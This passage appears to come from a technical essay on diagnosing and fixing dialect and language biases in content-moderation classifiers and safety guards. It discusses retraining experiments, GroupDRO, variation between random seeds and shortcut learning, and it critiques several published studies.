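For a linear probe, erasing v from the activations it reads changes the raw score by −(w · v)(h · v), which the auditor can calculate without running an experiment. Erasing the feature at an earlier layer is more informative, because the later layers may rebuild it from other information. These tests all require access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor can't run them on a commercial moderation service that returns only scores.

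## Does a fix that works show what the cause was?

A developer can test a suspected cause by removing it from the training data, training the classifier again and checking whether the errors fall. A fall in errors doesn't prove that the suspected cause was the real one, because some fixes work whatever the cause. For example, raising the threshold removes false positives whether they came from bad labels, a dialect or the subject of the messages.

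A successful fix supports a diagnosis only to the extent that it would have failed if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks dialect and slang are equally likely to be causing a filter's false positives, and adds dialect messages to the training data. The fix has a 90% chance of working if dialect is the cause, and an 80% chance if slang is, because the messages also contain slang. Success then raises the probability that dialect is the cause from 50% to only 53%. If the messages contained no slang, the 80% chance might drop to 10%, and success would raise the probability that dialect is the cause to 90%.

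*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) describes two fixes that worked for a different reason than their inventors thought. Models that answer questions about pictures seemed to ignore the relevant part of the picture, so both methods trained them to rely on regions that people had marked as important. Published accuracy on one test rose from 40.1% to 46.7% with one method and to 49.5% with the other. But accuracy also improved when random marks replaced the human ones, so the models didn't need to be shown the right regions to improve.

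Something can also be enough to cause errors in a new model without having caused them in the deployed one. For example, a filter trained without any dialect text may over-flag dialect, but the deployed filter's errors may come from training on plenty of dialect text with the wrong labels.

Retraining a classifier is a good test of the cause when the versions differ in only one property of their training data. The amount of data should stay the same, because more data might itself improve the results. Researchers should also train each version with many random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the examples, because two runs on identical data can produce different gaps.

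### Retraining an image filter

Kim and colleagues followed this design in their audit of image filters. They trained DistilBERT, the language model underlying NSFW-T, to separate their harmful prompts from their harmless ones. They used nine tenths of the prompts for training and the rest for testing, with all six versions of each prompt on the same side of the split. Every training set had about 4,150 prompts, and only the share in standard English varied.

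The table shows the average absolute difference in false positive rate between the dialects and standard English. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across ten seeds. The last column is the accuracy for the worst of 12 groups, one for each combination of language variety and label.

| Standard English in training | Training method | False positive gap (points) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
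| 100% | Ordinary | 11.47 ± 7.35 | 68.2% |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 5.24 ± 6.80 | 84.6% |
| | Balanced sampling | 3.00 ± 5.56 | 90.8% |
| | GroupDRO | 2.93 ± 5.92 | 91.5% |
| 99% | Ordinary | 0.12 ± 0.25 | 99.5% |
| | Balanced sampling | 0.06 ± 0.15 | 99.7% |
| | GroupDRO | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 99.9% |
| One sixth | Ordinary | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 99.95% |

In a training set of this size, 1% is about 42 prompts, shared among five dialects. Adding these few prompts nearly removed a gap of 11.5 points. The change is almost five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Within this experiment, the lack of dialect prompts caused the gap.

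It is less clear what the filter learned from the 42 prompts. The rewrites contain slang as well as dialect, so it may have learned that harmless prompts can be casual. To find out, the researchers could replace them with 42 casual rewrites in standard English. If the gap disappeared again, that would mean the original training data lacked harmless prompts in casual language. Dixon and colleagues used a similar control when they compared targeted Wikipedia passages with random ones.

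### Balanced sampling and GroupDRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the labels. When dialect makes up 0.5% of the examples, about 21 prompts here, it hardly affects the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise the largest L₉ among the groups g

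where L₉ is the average loss in group g. In practice, each group has a weight q₉, which the method updates after every batch of examples:

q₉ ← q₉ · exp(η · L₉)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant η sets how fast the weights change, and groups with higher losses gain weight.

Kim and colleagues' version of GroupDRO also fills each batch with equal numbers of examples from the 12 groups, on average, which raises the dialects' share of each batch from 0.5% to 83%. To separate the effect of balanced sampling from that of the worst-group objective, Kim and colleagues trained another version with balanced batches and the ordinary average loss. When the training data was 99.5% standard English, balanced sampling accounted for 2.2 points of the improvement and the worst-group objective for less than 0.1. A team that had tried only the full method could easily have credited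 the objective.

The objective may have had little chance to help. Kim and colleagues set η to 0.01, so a group whose loss stayed one unit above the others' would take about 70 batches to double its relative weight, and a model can probably memorise a couple of examples per group before then. The objective does seem to matter in other settings. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists results on four datasets. GroupDRO had better worst-group accuracy than balanced sampling on three of them, including the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds (91.4% against 87.6%), but did worse on CivilComments, a collection of online comments (70.0% against 72.0%).

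### Variation between seeds

Ten seeds are too few to establish even the benefit of balanced sampling. Its 2.2-point improvement has a standard error of about 2.8 points if the runs are independent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GroupDRO's extra gain is well within the variation between seeds, but so is the larger gain they attribute to sampling. Reliably detecting a 2.2-point difference would take about 120 seeds per method. That would be feasible, since all 170 of their training runs used only a small part of a budget of about 160 GPU-hours.

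If the training data contain no dialect, many different models fit them equally well, including some that handle dialect well and others that handle it badly. The variation may arise because the seed determines which of these models training produces.

A developer is most likely to investigate a deployed classifier with an unusually large gap, which may be partly due to an unlucky seed. Retraining with a new seed will tend to shrink that gap even if the data haven't changed. If the gap averages 11.5 points across runs and the deployed model's gap is 20, a drop to 12 after a fix may have nothing to do with the fix. The developer should therefore also retrain several times on the original data.

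Research on other classifiers has found the same instability. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), accuracy on Asian faces, the minority group in a photo dataset, varied about three times as much between training runs as overall accuracy did. The random seed mattered more than any other training choice. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites a study of bias remedies for clinical texts that found no statistically significant improvement after accounting for random variation.

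### Was the task too easy?

The harmless prompts in the image audit are lists of keywords made from photo captions. The harmful prompts came from a different collection, and many are ordinary sentences, such as one about a thief breaking into a van. A filter could therefore separate the two sets by format without detecting harm.

When the training data covered all six varieties equally, the filters were almost 100% accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to real differences between safe and harmful concepts, but a difference in format would have the same effect. Keeping all versions of a prompt together in either the training set or the test set doesn't rule out format as the cause, because both sets come from the same two sources.

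Format could also explain why the gap appeared only on harmless prompts. Rewriting a keyword list in dialect makes it more like a sentence, and so more like the harmful set. A harmful sentence rewritten in dialect is still a sentence, so the filter would keep flagging it. The 42 added prompts would then have trained the filter to recognize what the harmless set looks like after rewriting. To test this, the researchers could run the same filters on harmful prompts written as keyword lists and harmless ones written as sentences.

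Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much such differences between sources can inflate results. Fomin trained probes to recognise malicious prompts in 18 datasets, many of which contained only malicious or only benign prompts. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out for testing. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap.

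### From the new filter to the deployed one

Kim and colleagues conclude that the dialect penalty results directly from training almost entirely on standard English. One result seems to support applying this conclusion to NSFW-T. The average absolute difference between its false positive rates on the dialects and on standard English is 11.7 points, almost the same as the 11.5 points for the filters trained without dialect.

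The rest of the error pattern doesn't match. NSFW-T's detection rate for harmful prompts differed by about five points on average, while the retrained filters showed no difference. NSFW-T also flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English and fewer in Jamaican English. The retrained filters can hardly have shown the same drop, because their averages imply almost no false positives in standard English.

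The experiment shows that missing dialect data can produce a gap in a filter of this design. To find out whether missing dialect data caused NSFW-T's gap, researchers would need NSFW-T's own training data. They could count the dialect examples in it, check their labels, and retrain the filter with some of the standard English replaced by correctly labelled dialect.

### A Chinese sentence about the weather

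*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a fix that created a new fault. A guard trained only on English missed far more harmful prompts when they were translated, so in an early design the developers translated harmful training prompts into other languages but left the harmless ones in English. The guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers concluded that it had learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and began translating each harmful prompt together with a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

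This diagnosis is plausible, and the English-only guard's misses are evidence against the alternative explanation that a guard treats any unfamiliar script as dangerous. But *HaloGuard 1.0* gives no error rates for the early design. The finished version also filters out refused and garbled translations, so the balance of labels may not be the only thing that changed.

To confirm the diagnosis, the developers could train four versions of the guard from the same base model, with the same number of examples and several seeds each. The table shows how often each version should flag harmless Chinese sentences under the two explanations.

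| Training prompts translated into Chinese | Script became a sign of harm | Any unfamiliar script draws flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rarely | Often |
| Harmful only | Often | Often |
| Harmless only | Rarely | Rarely |
| Both | Rarely | Rarely |

Native speakers should write some of the test sentences, because the guard might have learned to recognise machine translation instead of the script. A stronger test would translate only harmful prompts into Chinese and only harmless ones into Korean, then swap the languages. If the diagnosis is right, the swap should move the false positives from Chinese to Korean. The language would be a planted signal, like the hospital tags that Adebayo and colleagues added to X-rays.

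The released training data are less balanced than the developers' description suggests. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports about as many harmful prompts as safe ones in each language, but in its own breakdown harmful prompts make up 45% of the English data, 25% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data combined, 29% of the data in Indian languages and 27% of the data in the European and Semitic group. A guard trained on this mix could learn the opposite shortcut, that a prompt in a language other than English is less likely to be harmful.

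Adding harmless translations also made the guard catch fewer harmful prompts in English in one build, where the translations grew to 65.6% of the data. The developers cut that share to 44.7% in the release.

Adding languages to a probe's training data sometimes doesn't help. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests that switch between languages, and the probes performed close to guessing. Retraining the harm probe on ten languages changed the average AUC by −0.006, and a repeat changed it by −0.005. This is evidence against missing training languages as the cause, but only for this kind of retraining. Retraining a probe doesn't change the model whose activations it reads, so if those activations represent mixed-language requests poorly, more training examples for the probe won't help.

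### Swearing, dialect and relabelled tweets

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues compared several fixes for a toxicity classifier. One method trains the classifier alongside a simple model that receives only the suspected cue, such as the number of swear words and identity terms. This encourages the classifier to learn what the simple model can't capture. The researchers discard the simple model after training.

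The method cut false positives among tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 44.6% when it targeted those words, but only from 16.8% to 16.1% among AAE tweets when it targeted dialect. The study reports no AAE results for the version that targeted swear words, so it doesn't show how much of the dialect problem came from swearing.

Another fix kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a model to learn. False positives among AAE tweets fell to 13.7%, compared with 16.7% for a random third, so the drop didn't come from using less data. But on tweets from people who had reported their race, the gap between Black and white authors barely changed, from 5.4 points to 5.3. An audit using only one of these measures would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

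Relabelling reduced false positives among African American English (AAE) tweets the most, to 12.7%. It changed a tweet's toxic label if the tweet's translation into white-aligned English no longer counted as toxic. GPT-3 produced the translations, given only four examples. Relabelling changed the labels of about 12% of the toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of these changes and on average agreed with 84%.

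This fix acts on several possible causes at once. GPT-3 often removed swearing along with the dialect, and in one case replaced a swear word with "like". Zhou and colleagues warn that two versions may not deserve the same label if a word has changed. The relabelling also reduced the number of toxic AAE examples, which could lower the classifier's scores for AAE even if the new labels were wrong. A control would be to relabel 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets. If false positives fell just as far, the original drop would not be evidence that the translations had identified mislabelled tweets.

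### Did fewer false positives mean more misses?

With the method aimed at swear words, F1 on tweets containing them fell from 97.3% to 90.4% even though there were fewer false positives, so the classifier must have missed more of the tweets labelled toxic. With relabelling, overall F1 fell from 92.3% to 91.6%, but this is hard to interpret because the test labels have the same biases as the original training labels.

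Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, reduced both kinds of error. They trained a classifier to recognise offensive posts and trained some versions on extra tasks at the same time. One extra task was recognising AAE. Four others were recognising lewdness, intent to offend, whether a post targets a group and whether its author belongs to that group. The table gives the results for offensiveness in AAE posts, averaged over five seeds.

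| Tasks learned | Harmless AAE posts flagged | Offensive AAE posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 8.2% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 6.2% |
| Offensiveness and the four others | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| All six | 35.3% | 6.5% |

The four other tasks reduced false positives more than the dialect task did, without any dialect labels, and adding the dialect task to them made false positives more common again. These results weaken the evidence from the first two rows that the classifier had needed to learn about dialect. Spliethöver and colleagues see the dialect task as helping the classifier separate dialect from offence, which may be true when it is the only extra task. Training with a meaningless extra task, such as predicting randomly assigned labels, would show how much of the improvement comes from learning several tasks at once.

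The lower miss rates show that reducing false positives doesn't have to let more offensive posts through. However, both error rates depend on human labels, and the researchers acknowledge that annotators may have mistaken dialect for offence. If they did, some of the "offensive" posts the classifier newly caught were harmless.
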